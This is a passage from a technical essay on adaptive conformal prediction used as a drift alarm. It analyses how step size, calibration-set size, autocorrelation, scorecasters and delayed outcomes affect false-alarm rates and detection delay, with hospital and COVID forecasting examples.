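A fixed limit on the raw sum therefore makes sense with a separate tracker, where a lasting shift leaves a lasting change in the sum. If the right threshold doubles to 5 days, the sum eventually settles about six misses higher. In the version that adds to the previous threshold, even a permanent shift raises the sum only temporarily. The sum has to return to zero, which takes a period of too few misses and so a threshold above the new ideal. An analyst watching the sum would then think the shift had ended, because only the threshold shows that the errors are still larger. Anyone setting a limit has to check which formula the software uses, because all three are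 called conformal PID control.

A scaled step also disrupts the middle column, because the sum can change even when the threshold ends up where it started. Suppose one miss arrives while the outlier keeps the step at 3 days, and only hits follow once the step is back at 0.42. After 64 hits, the threshold has lost the 2.7 days it gained from the miss, but the sum is 5.5 lower than before the miss.

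### The scorecaster

The third part is a second forecasting model, which predicts the next score from past data. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the controller as

q_{t+1} = q̂_{t+1} + r_t(E_t),

where q̂_{t+1} is the scorecaster's prediction. Subtracting q̂ from both the score and the threshold changes neither hits nor misses. The integrator is thus really controlling the leftover score, the part that the scorecaster failed to predict. If errors grow by 0.1 days a week and the scorecaster has learned this, the leftover scores look the same every week, misses stay at the target rate, and the integrator has nothing to correct. The drift is still in q_t, but it got there through q̂.

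In a real example, the base forecast for COVID-19 deaths in California was the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. It predicted deaths four weeks ahead with 80% intervals. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble kept predicting too few deaths. Its intervals missed in 8 of 10 weeks (20% coverage), compared with 3 of 10 (70% coverage) when conformal PID control was added.

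An 80% interval should miss twice in ten weeks, so the ensemble's eight misses were six too many and the corrected version's three were one too many. If the intervals were calibrated and misses were independent, eight or more misses in ten weeks would happen about once in 13,000 tries, and three or more about once in three. The first figure is too extreme because four-week forecasts overlap, which makes misses cluster. No usable alarm on the running sum would have fired on the corrected intervals, even though the underlying forecast was in a serious and lasting failure.

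Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the scorecaster for the improvement. It used recent errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states. Most states had their winter waves at about the same time, so it could learn from errors in other states. They don't report a run without the scorecaster, so its exact share of the improvement is unknown. The correction also widened the intervals, which averaged 858 deaths over the two years, compared with 625 for the ensemble.

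Whether a quiet integrator is a problem depends on the drift. Electricity demand follows a daily cycle, and a forecaster that handles the cycle poorly makes errors that repeat daily. A scorecaster with a seasonal component predicts those errors, which prevents a daily false alarm. But a steady decline in a model's accuracy is also predictable from its recent errors, so the scorecaster will compensate for it as well. Someone who wants to catch the decline should plot both the scorecaster's output and the integrator's.

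A scorecaster adds noise when there is nothing for it to predict. Wu and colleagues added one to their own method on electricity data, with demand scaled from 0 to 1. The average interval width fell from 0.384 to 0.193 for a weak base forecaster but rose from 0.071 to 0.395 for the best of the three base forecasters. In the second case, much of the threshold's height has little to do with the base model's errors. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* leaves scorecasting out of its comparisons because scorecasting changes the distribution of the scores and makes the problem easier. There is a similar reason to keep it separate when monitoring for drift.

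### How the settings respond to a regime change

Liu and colleagues sketch how controllers with different settings respond to an abrupt change. An aggressive controller restores coverage quickly but then oscillates, a slow one misses too often for a long time, and a conservative one keeps coverage above the target with needlessly wide intervals. The sketch is schematic and not based on measurements, but it fits the arithmetic above. The slow controller leaves the clearest run of excess misses, while the aggressive one shifts its threshold immediately, but its oscillations then make that shift hard to see.

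Overall coverage barely distinguishes the settings. In one of their simulations, 343 controllers with the same forecasts and scorecaster all had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, although the controllers' tracker steps ranged from 0.025 to 0.2 times the recent spread of the scores. The same rise in the tracker therefore means eight times as many excess misses at the smallest step as at the largest, so a limit tuned on one controller won't carry over to another.

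Another of their simulations reuses the jumping mean from Gibbs and Candès, with the distance from zero as the score. The mean lies 0.075 standard deviations above or below zero for the first 2,000 steps and 1.5 above or below for the next 2,000, then goes back. The ideal threshold rises from about 1.65 to 2.78 and then returns. The jump has little effect on coverage. For a standard PID controller, the worst coverage over any 500 steps averaged 88.8%, compared with 89.2% in a companion simulation with no shift.

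On ACI's scale, the same jump takes the ideal level from 0.10 to about 0.005. If the mean had moved by 3 instead of 1.5, the ideal level would be 0.00002 and the ideal threshold 4.28, so the threshold would still easily separate a shift of 3 from one of 1.5. DtACI, which averages several copies of ACI, had a worst 500-step coverage of 86.1% with the jump and 87.8% without. Neither the level nor the threshold reflects the sign changes in the middle segment, where the mean flips between +1.5 and −1.5 every 500 steps, because the distance from zero has the same distribution either way. A monitor who cares about direction needs signed scores and a separate threshold for each side.

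Delayed outcomes help the monitor in one respect, because misses can add up in the running sum before any correction takes effect. Wang and Hyndman extend PID control to forecasts several steps ahead, where each interval is issued before the outcomes that might have corrected it arrive. With forecasts four weeks ahead, four intervals can no longer be corrected when the first affected outcome arrives. If the shift is severe enough that all four miss, the running sum rises by 3.6 at a 10% miscoverage target.

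## How often does the level cross a limit when nothing has changed?

The adapted level moves after every outcome, whether or not the data have changed, so an alarm on it will sometimes fire by chance. Suppose, as an ideal case, that the scores are exchangeable and the calibration set is so large that a prediction set built at level α_t misses the outcome with probability exactly α_t. With α = 0.1, the level falls by 0.9γ with probability α_t and otherwise rises by 0.1γ. The next move depends only on the current level, so the path is a Markov chain.

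### How far the level wanders

Each step multiplies the level's distance from α by (1 − γ) on average, so the level always tends back towards α. This is the same factor, (1 − cγ), as in the approach to the ideal level after a shift, with α as the centre and c = 1.

The size of the fluctuations follows from squaring the distance after one update, α_t − α + γ(α − err_t), and averaging. Once the path has settled into its long-run behaviour, the variance V is the same before and after a step, so

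V = V − 2γV + γ²α(1 − α), which gives V = γα(1 − α)/2.

Zaffran and colleagues prove that the level, cut off at 0 and 1, averages exactly α and that its variance approaches this value as γ shrinks. Their bounds also imply that the variance never exceeds this value and is at least two thirds of it when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005.

For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.015 at γ = 0.005, 0.030 at γ = 0.02 and 0.047 at γ = 0.05. At γ = 0.005, three excess misses lower the level by one standard deviation, and the fall from 0.10 to 0.05 in the earlier example of a lasting shift is only 3.3 standard deviations.

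The score threshold fluctuates in the same way. *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the update rule known in conformal PID control as the quantile tracker. It proves that the rule's long-run distribution approaches a normal curve as the step η shrinks, with variance ηα(1 − α)/(2f), where f is the density of the scores at the cut-off. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so for them f = 1 and the formula matches the one for ACI. For the hospital, with a cut-off of 2.5 days and a fixed step of 0.42 days, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.37 days, so the threshold typically strays by about 15% with no change in the data.

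### Why every limit within reach is crossed eventually

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the level moves on a grid with a spacing of 0.0005. It can't fall below −0.004 or rise above 1, so it has 2,009 possible values. It has a positive probability of getting from any of these values to any other through some sequence of hits and misses.

The level can take only finitely many values, so for any limit inside that range there are a number of steps N and a probability δ > 0 such that, wherever the level is now, it crosses the limit within the next N steps with probability at least δ. The probability that it hasn't crossed after k such stretches is at most (1 − δ)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The alarm will therefore eventually fire with probability one, and the same argument applies after each reset.

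This means that no fixed limit that the level can reach will cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm at, say, 5%, which is one of the two usual ways to limit false alarms. A test martingale can provide such a cap, but a limit on the level can only be set to give a long average run length or a low probability of a false alarm over a fixed period.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook gives a stronger theorem for a score threshold updated with a constant step size on independent data from one distribution. The true coverage of the sets keeps returning to values arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that with a fixed model and a rational α, this coverage equals both 0 and 1 infinitely often. But "infinitely often" doesn't indicate how long the wait is. For ACI with γ = 0.005, the average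 wait until the level first reaches zero is more than 10^15 steps, according to the formulas for the ideal chain. At γ = 0.05, zero is only about two standard deviations below the target, and the level reaches it routinely.

The other half of the theorem covers step sizes that shrink over time, for instance slightly faster than 1/√t. If the distribution of the scores stabilizes, coverage then converges to 1 − α and the fluctuations fade, so chance crossings are no longer certain. But a late shift would also barely move the path. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest raising the step size again whenever the distribution seems to have shifted, which would itself require a drift alarm.

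### The average wait for a false alarm

A natural first choice is a limit three standard deviations below α. To estimate its run length, replace the chain with a smooth random path that has the same pull towards the centre and the same variance. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed value. Martin, Kearney and Craster (2018), in *Long- and short-time asymptotics of the first-passage time*, give the average time it takes to reach a distant limit. For a limit a standard deviations from the centre, and with time measured in units of 1/γ steps, it is

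√(2π) × e^{a²/2} / a.

For a = 3 this is about 75, so the average wait is 75/γ steps, or 15,000 at γ = 0.005. The formula is accurate only for very distant limits. The exact integral, which Martin and colleagues also give, comes to about 87/γ, or 17,400 steps. The wait is very sensitive to the limit, and at 2.5 standard deviations the integral gives only 27/γ.

In an actual ACI run, the level rises in small steps and falls in steps nine times as large, so it can cross the limit only if a miss arrives while it is already close. Misses also become rarer as the level falls. At a level of 0.06, 6% of outcomes are misses rather than 10%. Both effects delay false alarms, and the smooth model leaves them out because it has a continuous path and equally strong noise at every level. The last column below comes from a calculation for the chain itself, which none of the works discussed here reports.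 It uses the exact miss probability at each level and approximates how far the final miss carries the level past the limit.

| Step size γ | Standard deviation | Limit, 3 standard deviations below 0.1 | Smooth estimate, 75/γ | Chain with its jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 15,000 steps | about 24,000 steps |
| 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 3,750 steps | about 11,000 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | −0.042 | 1,500 steps | never |

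At γ = 0.05 the limit is below zero, and the lowest level the chain can reach from 0.1 is −0.040, which is not low enough to cross it. The alarm could therefore never fire, even if the model failed completely. At γ = 0.02 the chain can reach the limit, but the smooth estimate is too short by a factor of almost three.

The normal approximation seems sound near the centre. Wei and colleagues used it to build 95% confidence intervals around the threshold in simulations with steps between 0.001 and 0.01. In most settings the intervals contained the true quantile in 92% to 96% of 500 runs. The worst result, 86%, came with the smallest step after 50,000 outcomes, perhaps because the threshold had not yet settled. These simulations don't test the approximation in the far tail, which is the part an alarm depends on.

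The wait for a false alarm also varies widely around its average. Martin and colleagues discuss the known result that the time to reach a distant limit is roughly exponentially distributed, because the influence of the path's earlier values fades long before it gets there. On a ward that scores 200 patients a day, an average wait of 24,000 steps means one false alarm every 120 days on average, but the chance of a false alarm in the first 25 days is still almost one in five.

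### Setting the limit by simulation

The chain is simple enough that simulating it is safer than relying on a formula. Each step uses one random number to draw a miss with probability α_t (0 if the level is negative, 1 if it is above 1), then applies the update and stores the new level.

*Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms (2017)*, a physics paper on extreme events, describes an efficient way to get average waits from such a path. Cut one long path into blocks that are longer than the path's memory, which here is about 1/γ steps, but shorter than the wait of interest. Then find the share p of blocks in which the path crosses the limit. Since rare crossings arrive almost like a Poisson process, meaning independently and at a constant rate, the average wait is

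−(block length) / ln(1 − p).

Suppose the ward wants an average run length of 10,000 steps with γ = 0.005. With blocks of 2,000 steps, p should be 1 − e^{−0.2}, or about 18%. The analyst records the lowest level in each block and sets the limit at the value that 18% of these minima are at or below. With 10,000 blocks, the sampling error in p is about 2% of its value. The calculation for the chain suggests a limit close to 0.060, or eight excess misses.

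The analyst can instead control the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period by simulating many runs of that length, each starting at α, and recording the lowest level in each run. If the limit is set at the 5th percentile of those lowest levels, about 5% of such periods will contain a false alarm.

### A small calibration set moves the centre

These results assume a perfectly estimated cut-off, which Zaffran and colleagues state is their main simplification. A real calibration set is a random sample. If it contains too many large scores, the cut-off is too high, the prediction sets miss too rarely and the level settles above 0.1. If it contains too few, the level settles below 0.1, as it would after a harmful shift.

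This is consistent with the guarantee of split conformal prediction, which averages over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, while a deployed model has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that misses at a fixed level are independent if every new case joins the calibration data and no two scores are equal. If all new cases share one fixed calibration set, its error affects them all and the misses are no longer independent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting (2025)* describes ACI with the original calibration set kept throughout.

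The level settles near the share of calibration scores above the true 90% cut-off. For n calibration scores, this share has a standard deviation of √(0.09/n). The table shows how long the level takes to cross a limit of 0.055 at γ = 0.005 when its centre is one standard deviation below 0.1. These waits are rough because they come from the integral for the smooth model.

| Calibration scores | Standard deviation of the centre | Centre, if one standard deviation low | Average wait for a false alarm |
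|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.100 | 17,400 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.097 | 10,600 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0905 | 4,300 steps |
| 99 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 700 steps |

Between one in eight and one in six calibration sets put the centre at least this low. For the hospital with 99 past cases, a limit that should give a false alarm every few months could therefore give one within days. If the centre were instead displaced upwards by the same amount, it would be at 0.13, five standard deviations above the limit. False alarms would almost stop, but a real shift would have to push the level much further down to set off an alarm.

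Adding new scores to the calibration set reduces the displacement but causes the forgetting described earlier. With a rolling window, the centre keeps moving as scores enter and leave. The centre's standard deviation is about 0.008 for a window of 1,250 scores and 0.019 for a window of 250, but the level only partly follows the faster movements.

A monitor can also keep the calibration set fixed and set the limit relative to the path's average during a period known to be normal. At γ = 0.005, averaging over 2,000 steps locates the centre to within about 0.007, compared with 0.030 from 99 calibration scores. But a shift during those 2,000 steps would become part of the baseline.

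A simulation needs to include this uncertainty. If the analyst resamples outcomes from the calibration scores, the simulated data match the calibration set perfectly and the centre stays near 0.1. Each simulated run should start with a fresh calibration set, the same size as the real one, drawn from a model of the scores or from a larger archive.

### Autocorrelated errors widen the swings

In many streams, one bad forecast tends to follow another, so misses come in clusters. Each cluster pushes the level down several times in quick succession.

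Zaffran and colleagues analyse prediction errors that follow an AR(1) process, in which each error equals φ times the previous one plus fresh noise. They assume that the long-run distribution of the errors is known exactly and that the errors stay within a large bound. The level alone is no longer a Markov chain, because the last error also affects the chance of the next miss. The level and the last error together still form a Markov chain, which has a unique long-run distribution and keeps returning to every region of its range. The level is therefore still certain to cross any fixed limit within its reach eventually.

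Their theorem gives no formula for the variance, but a standard approximation does. If the correlation between misses fades well within 1/γ steps, the variance grows by the factor 1 + 2(r_1 + r_2 + …), where r_k is the correlation between misses k steps apart at a fixed level. For normally distributed errors, intervals centred on the prediction, γ = 0.005 and a limit of 0.055, the results are:

| φ | Variance factor | Standard deviation of the level | Average wait for a false alarm |
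|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.015 | 17,400 steps |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.020 | 3,500 steps |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.039 | 500 steps |

The last row is only a rough guide, since a level that varies this widely sometimes reaches zero. The middle row is perhaps more worrying. In simulations of a million steps, Zaffran and colleagues found that with φ = 0.6 the average interval length depended on γ in much the same way as with independent errors. Someone who checks only the interval lengths would probably see no reason to worry about the correlation, even though the correlation makes false alarms five times as frequent.

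In their toy example with φ = 0.99, the level dips during long runs of large errors and climbs in a quieter stretch. As it climbs, ACI narrows its intervals so much that they miss outcomes whose errors are small compared with those in the calibration set.

Strong autocorrelation also makes a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. In the toy example, φ = 0.99 gives a variance factor of about 70, so the 500 calibration scores locate the cut-off only about as precisely as seven independent scores would. The centre of the path is therefore highly uncertain too, which helps to explain the fixed level's poor coverage in that example.

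For a stream like this, simulating independent misses would put the limit far too close to the target. The analyst should first check whether misses cluster at a fixed level. If they do, the simulation should generate errors from a fitted time-series model or replay long unbroken stretches of past data to keep the clusters intact.

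## Does a large step size spoil the alarm?

An alarm needs the level to stay steady when nothing has changed, which calls for a small step size. But a large step size restores coverage sooner after a shift, so people who rely on the prediction sets want one. The table shows this tradeoff for the lasting shift used earlier, in which α* moves from 0.10 to 0.05.

| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.05 |
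|---|---|---|---|
| Time to adapt, roughly 1/γ | 200 steps | 50 steps | 20 steps |
| Steps to cover nine tenths of the distance | 485 | 120 | 47 |
| Standard deviation of the level without a shift | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| Fall in the level, in standard deviations | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Excess misses until coverage is restored | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

The level falls by 0.05 in every column. Its random fluctuation grows with the square root of the step size γ, so quadrupling γ halves the fall when measured in standard deviations. Quadrupling γ also cuts the number of excess misses, 0.05/γ, to a quarter.

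With γ = 0.05, ACI restores coverage after a single excess miss. A coverage monitor then has almost no excess misses to detect, and the adapted level moves to a value it often reaches by chance. With γ = 0.005, the shift in the level is easy to distinguish from chance variation, but ten more patients get a prediction set that misses their outcome.

Coverage does not reveal when the step size is too large for an alarm. In *AdaptiveConformal*, Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023) ran ACI with several step sizes γ on 500 independent draws from one fixed distribution. Coverage stayed near its 80% target, while the total up-and-down movement of the interval width rose steeply with γ.

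### Alarms with the same false-alarm rate

The fall in standard deviations doesn't determine how long an alarm takes, because a faster level also has more chances to cross its limit. The comparison therefore uses a limit for each step size that gives about the same run length when nothing has changed. The delays below were calculated for the ideal chain, using the two-piece miss-rate curve from Gibbs and Candès, and none of the works discussed here reports them. The delay for γ = 0.005 comes from the smooth approximation and is rougher than the other two.

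| Step size γ | Limit | Average run length without a shift | Average delay after the shift | Excess misses at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.060 | about 10,000 steps | about 280 steps | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | about 11,000 steps | about 370 steps | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | −0.035 | about 11,000 steps | about 1,300 steps | 2.7 |

Raising the step size from 0.005 to 0.02 harms the alarm less than the first table suggests, but raising it to 0.05 is much worse. At 0.05 the limit has to lie below zero, and the adapted level can reach it only through a miss at a level of 0.005 or 0.010. Sets built at those levels cover nearly everything, so even after the shift they miss only 1% and 2% of the time on the two-piece curve. If the errors are normally distributed, the rates are about 1.8% and 3.0%, and the alarm would probably come sooner, though still late.

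A step below 0.005 doesn't help with this shift either. By the smooth approximation, γ = 0.001 gives a delay of about 300 steps, and total excess misses rise to 50. The level is very steady at that step size but moves very slowly.

The last column complicates the picture. The alarm with γ = 0.05 is the slowest by far, yet it fires after the fewest excess misses, because ACI has long since repaired the coverage. What a late alarm costs in that case is time spent with a worse model and wider sets. A team that cares only about coverage might reasonably accept this. A team that wants to know when to retrain the model should not. (Averaging the path over time would recover some of the signal at large steps.)

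### The step that is best for coverage

Gibbs and Candès prove a bound that shows what the step size does for coverage. They assume an environment that switches between unobserved states according to a Markov chain, with independent data given the states, a fixed model and a fixed calibration set. They also assume that ACI has been running long enough to settle into its long-run behaviour. Let D be the average distance that α* moves in one step, and let L be the steepest slope of the miss-rate curve M, which is 1 in the ideal case. Then

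average of (M(α_t) − α)² ≤ L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

A larger step shrinks the first term, which comes from the level lagging behind a moving α*, but increases the second, which comes from the level's own noise. The bound is smallest at γ = √(2D). A related theorem in the same paper, on how far the miss rate over a long stretch can stray from α, has the same two kinds of term, one proportional to γ and one to 1/γ.

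Solving the formula for the time between shifts shows which streams suit each step size. If α* moves by 0.05 at each shift and stays constant in between, γ = 0.005 minimises the bound when shifts come every 4,000 time steps, γ = 0.02 when they come every 250, and γ = 0.05 when they come every 40. An alarm makes little sense on a stream that shifts every 40 time steps, because the stream has no settled state to depart from.

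Both terms of the bound are loose, however. The proof replaces (α − err_t)² by its maximum of 1, when its average is α(1 − α), or 0.09. It also allows the level to be almost 1 away from α*, when the gap after this shift is 0.05. A direct calculation is easy if each shift has size d, shifts come every N steps, and the curve has slope 1. After a shift the squared gap adds up to d²/(2γ), and the noise contributes γα(1 − α)/2 at every step. The average squared gap is then

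d²/(2γN) + γα(1 − α)/2,

which is smallest at γ = d/√(Nα(1 − α)). With d = 0.05, a step of 0.005 is best when shifts come every 1,100 steps or so. If they come every 4,000 steps the best step is 0.0026, about half of what the bound suggests.

When shifts are rare, a small step size is better for both average coverage and the alarm, so by this measure the two hardly conflict. There is still reason to use a larger step size, because an average over thousands of time steps hides a week of poor coverage. The excess misses all fall on the patients who arrive just after the shift.

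Gibbs and Candès don't apply their formula, since D is unknown in practice. They report that values of γ above 0.005 also protected coverage in their experiments, and that very small values made ACI behave much like a method with a fixed level. An alarm for market turbulence would need the undivided score, and the conflict is sharpest with that score in their stock data. They suggest a larger γ to reduce the score's wide swings in coverage.

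#### What a large step costs in interval length

Zaffran and colleagues worked out what ACI costs when it has nothing to correct. With exchangeable scores and a perfectly known score distribution, the average interval length is

L_0 + Q''(1 − α) × γα(1 − α)/2,

plus smaller terms. L_0 is the length at a fixed level and Q'' is the curvature of the quantile function, which gives the cut-off for each coverage rate. The curvature is positive for common distributions: lowering the level widens the interval by more than raising it by the same amount narrows it. A fluctuating level therefore produces longer intervals on average, and the cost grows in proportion to γ.

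For normally distributed errors and α = 0.1, this formula gives an increase of 0.3% at γ = 0.005, 1.1% at γ = 0.02 and 2.6% at γ = 0.05. Zaffran and colleagues quote 1.59% at γ = 0.03 and 3.38% at γ = 0.05 for a target of 0.01. The 1.59% figure matches the formula only for a target of 0.1, so the stated target may be a mistake. None of these figures accounts for infinite intervals, which have to be left out or capped before an average length can be computed.

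*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (September 2026) found that larger step sizes did similarly little harm to the intervals in simulations with independent normal errors. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss, proportional to how far outside the interval the outcome fell. It rose 7%, from about 4.15 at γ = 0.001 to 4.43 at γ = 0.128. Coverage dropped below 89% only at γ = 0.128.

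These drawbacks are small, so an analyst who tunes the step size on coverage and interval length could easily choose γ = 0.02 without noticing that a shift now moves the miscoverage level by half as many standard deviations.

Autocorrelated errors can raise the tuned step size further. In their AR(1) simulations, Zaffran and colleagues looked for the γ that gave the shortest average interval. The best γ was zero for independent errors. It rose for moderate φ, because small errors tend to follow small errors and a quick update can exploit this, and fell again for φ close to 1, where steadier intervals worked better. An analyst who tunes for short intervals may therefore pick a large step on the kind of stream where clustered misses already cause false alarms.

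### Methods that choose their own step

Several methods adjust γ as they run instead of requiring a fixed value. This makes coverage more robust, but it also changes how to interpret the path of the adapted level, because excess misses equal the fall in the level divided by γ only when γ is constant.

AgACI, which Zaffran and colleagues introduced, runs many copies of ACI, each with its own step size. It averages their upper interval limits and, separately, their lower limits, weighting each copy's limits by how well they have done so far. As Susmann and colleagues point out, AgACI doesn't produce a single sequence of adapted parameters, so there is no combined miscoverage level on which to set an alarm.

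DtACI instead averages the copies' levels, so it does have a path. But the average can move either because the copies' levels change or because weight shifts between copies with different levels. A fall of 0.02 in the DtACI level therefore doesn't correspond to any particular number of misses.

#### Could the weights themselves be the signal?

After a sudden shift, the copies with large step sizes adapt first and should gain weight. So the weight on those copies, or the weighted average step size, looks like a natural drift signal.

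The closest thing to evidence is the jumping-mean simulation in the 2023 paper by Gibbs and Candès, where the jumps are large only in the middle third of the run. DtACI's average step size rose when the large jumps began and fell after they ended. AgACI's rose late and never came back down, because AgACI weights all past losses about equally, while DtACI gives more weight to recent ones. Gibbs and Candès use this comparison to explain differences in coverage, but they don't set a limit on the average step size or count false alarms.

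Susmann and colleagues use AgACI's weights to tune the grid of step sizes. If most of the weight is on the smallest or largest step, they advise trying smaller or larger steps. In their example with independent data, the smallest step received much of the weight for the lower interval limit. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the weights as an alarm.

DtACI's formulas give some idea of how such an alarm would do. For each outcome, let β_t be the highest level at which the set would still have contained it. A copy with level a then incurs the loss

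- α(β_t − a) if β_t is above a, which means a hit with a set larger than necessary;
- (1 − α)(a − β_t) if β_t is below a, which means a miss.

DtACI multiplies each copy's weight by e^(−η × loss) and then spreads a small share σ of the total weight evenly across the copies, so that none drops out permanently. With α = 0.1, eight copies and the recommended settings, η is about 2.8 and σ is 0.001.

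The figures here are estimates from these formulas and don't appear in the paper. In the earlier example, where α* shifts from 0.10 to 0.05, a copy whose level is still at 0.10 loses about 0.0012 more per step than a copy at 0.05. The fastest copy (γ = 0.128) loses more than twice that through its own fluctuations, so it does worse than the slowest copy (γ = 0.001) even right after the shift. A copy with γ = 0.032 does better than the slowest copy, but its weight relative to that copy rises by only a few percent over the first 100 steps, so the weights would be a poor alarm for a shift of this size.

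If the shift is larger, however, and the mean in the simulation jumps from the centre to 1.5 standard deviations above it, a copy at 0.10 incurs about 0.03 more loss per step than one at the new ideal level. In a dozen steps, it loses nearly two thirds of its weight relative to a well-placed copy. But by then its sets have missed about seven of the twelve outcomes, and a simple count of misses would also have raised the alarm.

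A jump of the same size in the harmless direction increases a slow copy's loss just as much. The weights would therefore rise if the model suddenly improved, and after a permanent deterioration they would fall again once the slow copies caught up. They measure how unsettled the stream has been recently, which could help an analyst decide whether a dip in the level deserves attention, but they don't indicate the direction of a change or whether it has lasted.

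#### A slow copy for the alarm

Running parallel copies, as some methods already do, could avoid the conflict more simply. Each copy has a fixed γ and updates on its own hits and misses, whether or not its sets reach a user. A hospital could issue sets from a copy with γ = 0.05, or from DtACI, and put the alarm on a copy with γ = 0.005. The slow copy's ten excess misses would then appear only in the monitoring record. Zaffran and colleagues note that the copies share the same model and calibration set, so each extra copy only requires computing one more cut-off.

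This arrangement follows from the design, but none of the papers on these methods evaluates it. It removes only the step-size conflict. The slow copy's level still has little room to fall once it is near zero, and it still returns to α if the shared calibration set takes in new scores. At a step size of zero, the slow copy becomes a threshold that doesn't adapt.

#### Steps that shrink over time

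With the decaying steps of Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, a shift takes more misses to correct the later it comes. Suppose ACI uses a step size of 0.05 × t^(−0.6), which is about 0.0008 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.0002 after 10,000. The shift from 0.10 to 0.05 then takes at least 63 excess misses to correct if it comes after 1,000 outcomes, and at least 250 if it comes after 10,000.

A decaying step slowly turns ACI back into a method with a fixed level. Late in the stream, a shift shows up in the ordinary coverage record again because ACI no longer corrects for it quickly, so users get poor coverage for a long time. An alarm on the path also needs a limit that moves closer to α as the noise shrinks. Dividing each move by its own step still recovers the count of excess misses, as it does for a scaled threshold.

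Scale-free online gradient descent, one of the five methods that Susmann and colleagues describe, shrinks its step size over time. It adjusts the score threshold and divides γ by the square root of the sum of all past squared updates. With a 10% target, a miss adds 0.81 to that sum and a hit adds 0.01, for an average of 0.09 per step. The effective step size after t outcomes is then about γ/(0.3√t).

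If the hospital's largest possible error is 10 days, the recommended γ is 10/√3, or 5.8 days. The effective step is 0.61 days after 1,000 patients and 0.19 days after 10,000. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5 days therefore takes about 4 excess misses after 1,000 patients and 13 after 10,000. A plot of the threshold would show the same rise both times, but more slowly the second time, and a reader who assumed a constant step would misjudge how many misses caused it.

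Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction instead starts a new copy of the scale-free method at every time step. A new copy takes large steps because its sum of past updates is still small. With the usual settings, half of all copies run for only 8 time steps, a quarter for 16, and so on. The method averages the running copies, weighting them by recent performance.

This lets the threshold respond quickly at any time, but also makes it fluctuate more. Susmann and colleagues simulated series with autocorrelated errors, using 25 data sets for each strength of correlation. Of the four methods they compared, the strongly adaptive method had interval widths that moved the most in total, and its coverage was slightly below the target. Its threshold averages copies of different ages and step sizes, so neither using a fixed limit nor converting the threshold into misses works well. The weight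 on very young copies might show that something has just changed, but it would have the same problems as the weights in DtACI.

#### Faster repair without a larger step

A method can also adapt faster without changing the step size. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) observe that most methods keep old prediction errors unchanged, even after the model has learned from new data. Their method recomputes the whole calibration set whenever an outcome arrives, using the error the current model would have made on each past case in the window had it never seen that case. For certain kinds of regression, a formula gives these errors without refitting the model each time.

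Jun and Ohn report intervals up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods, with coverage close to the target. They still use an ACI-type update for the level, but their calibration errors reflect the latest version of the model, which leaves less miscoverage for the level to correct. A small γ therefore doesn't guarantee a visible dip in the level, because the level doesn't need to move if another part of the system restores coverage first.

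### When outcomes arrive late

So far, we have assumed that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. If outcomes arrive τ steps later, no alarm that depends on misses can fire in the first τ steps after a shift. After that, the alarm's behavior depends on how the method handles the delayed outcomes.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* analyses the rule

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

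With τ = 5, the level for step 6 depends on the level and outcome at step 1, the level for step 7 on those at step 2, and so on. The rule amounts to five interleaved ACI runs, each updating once every five steps. The paper adds up the coverage bounds for the separate runs. If all the runs start at the same level, the total is τ times the bound without a delay.

A delay of τ steps also multiplies the tighter limit on excess misses by τ. With γ = 0.005 and a delay of 10 steps, the limit allows a miss rate of up to 31% over the first 1,000 steps, compared with 12.1% without a delay.

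The average of the τ levels changes by γ/τ times (α − err_t) with each outcome, so it behaves roughly like a single ACI level with step size γ/τ. This comparison isn't in the paper, but it lets us apply the first table to this design. For example, a step size of 0.05 with a delay of 10 gives an average path like the one for γ = 0.005, with ten excess misses and a fall of 3.3 standard deviations. A monitor should plot this average, because each run uses only a tenth of the data and is as noisy as ACI with γ = 0.05.

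In the hospital example, if the hospital admits 200 patients a day and they stay for six days on average, the delay τ is about 1,200 patients. With γ = 0.005, the 1,200 separate runs would need 12,000 excess misses in total to absorb the shift to α* = 0.05. The delay also varies, because a patient who stays past the upper end of the interval counts as a miss at that moment, while a long stay inside the interval remains unresolved until discharge.

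A different design keeps one level and updates it with each outcome as it arrives. Summing the updates shows that the total number of excess misses after a shift is again 0.05/γ. The level can overshoot, however, because it keeps falling in response to misses from sets that ACI issued before its first correction. If the miss-rate curve has slope 1, a standard result for delayed feedback implies that the average path starts to overshoot when γτ exceeds about 0.37, and that the swings grow instead of dying out when γτ exceeds about 1.6. At γ = 0.05 these thresholds are delays of about 7 and 31 steps, and at γ = 0.005 they are about 74 and 314. A large step combined with a long delay can therefore produce deep dips in the level even without a shift.

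#### The best step under delay

The delayed version of the coverage bound has the same form as the original, but D becomes the average distance that α* moves over τ steps. The γ that minimises the bound is again the square root of twice that distance. If α* drifts steadily in one direction, it moves τ times as far in τ steps as in one, so the best γ grows by a factor of √τ (about 3.2 for a delay of 10). The average path still gets slower, because its equivalent step, γ/τ, shrinks by the same factor.

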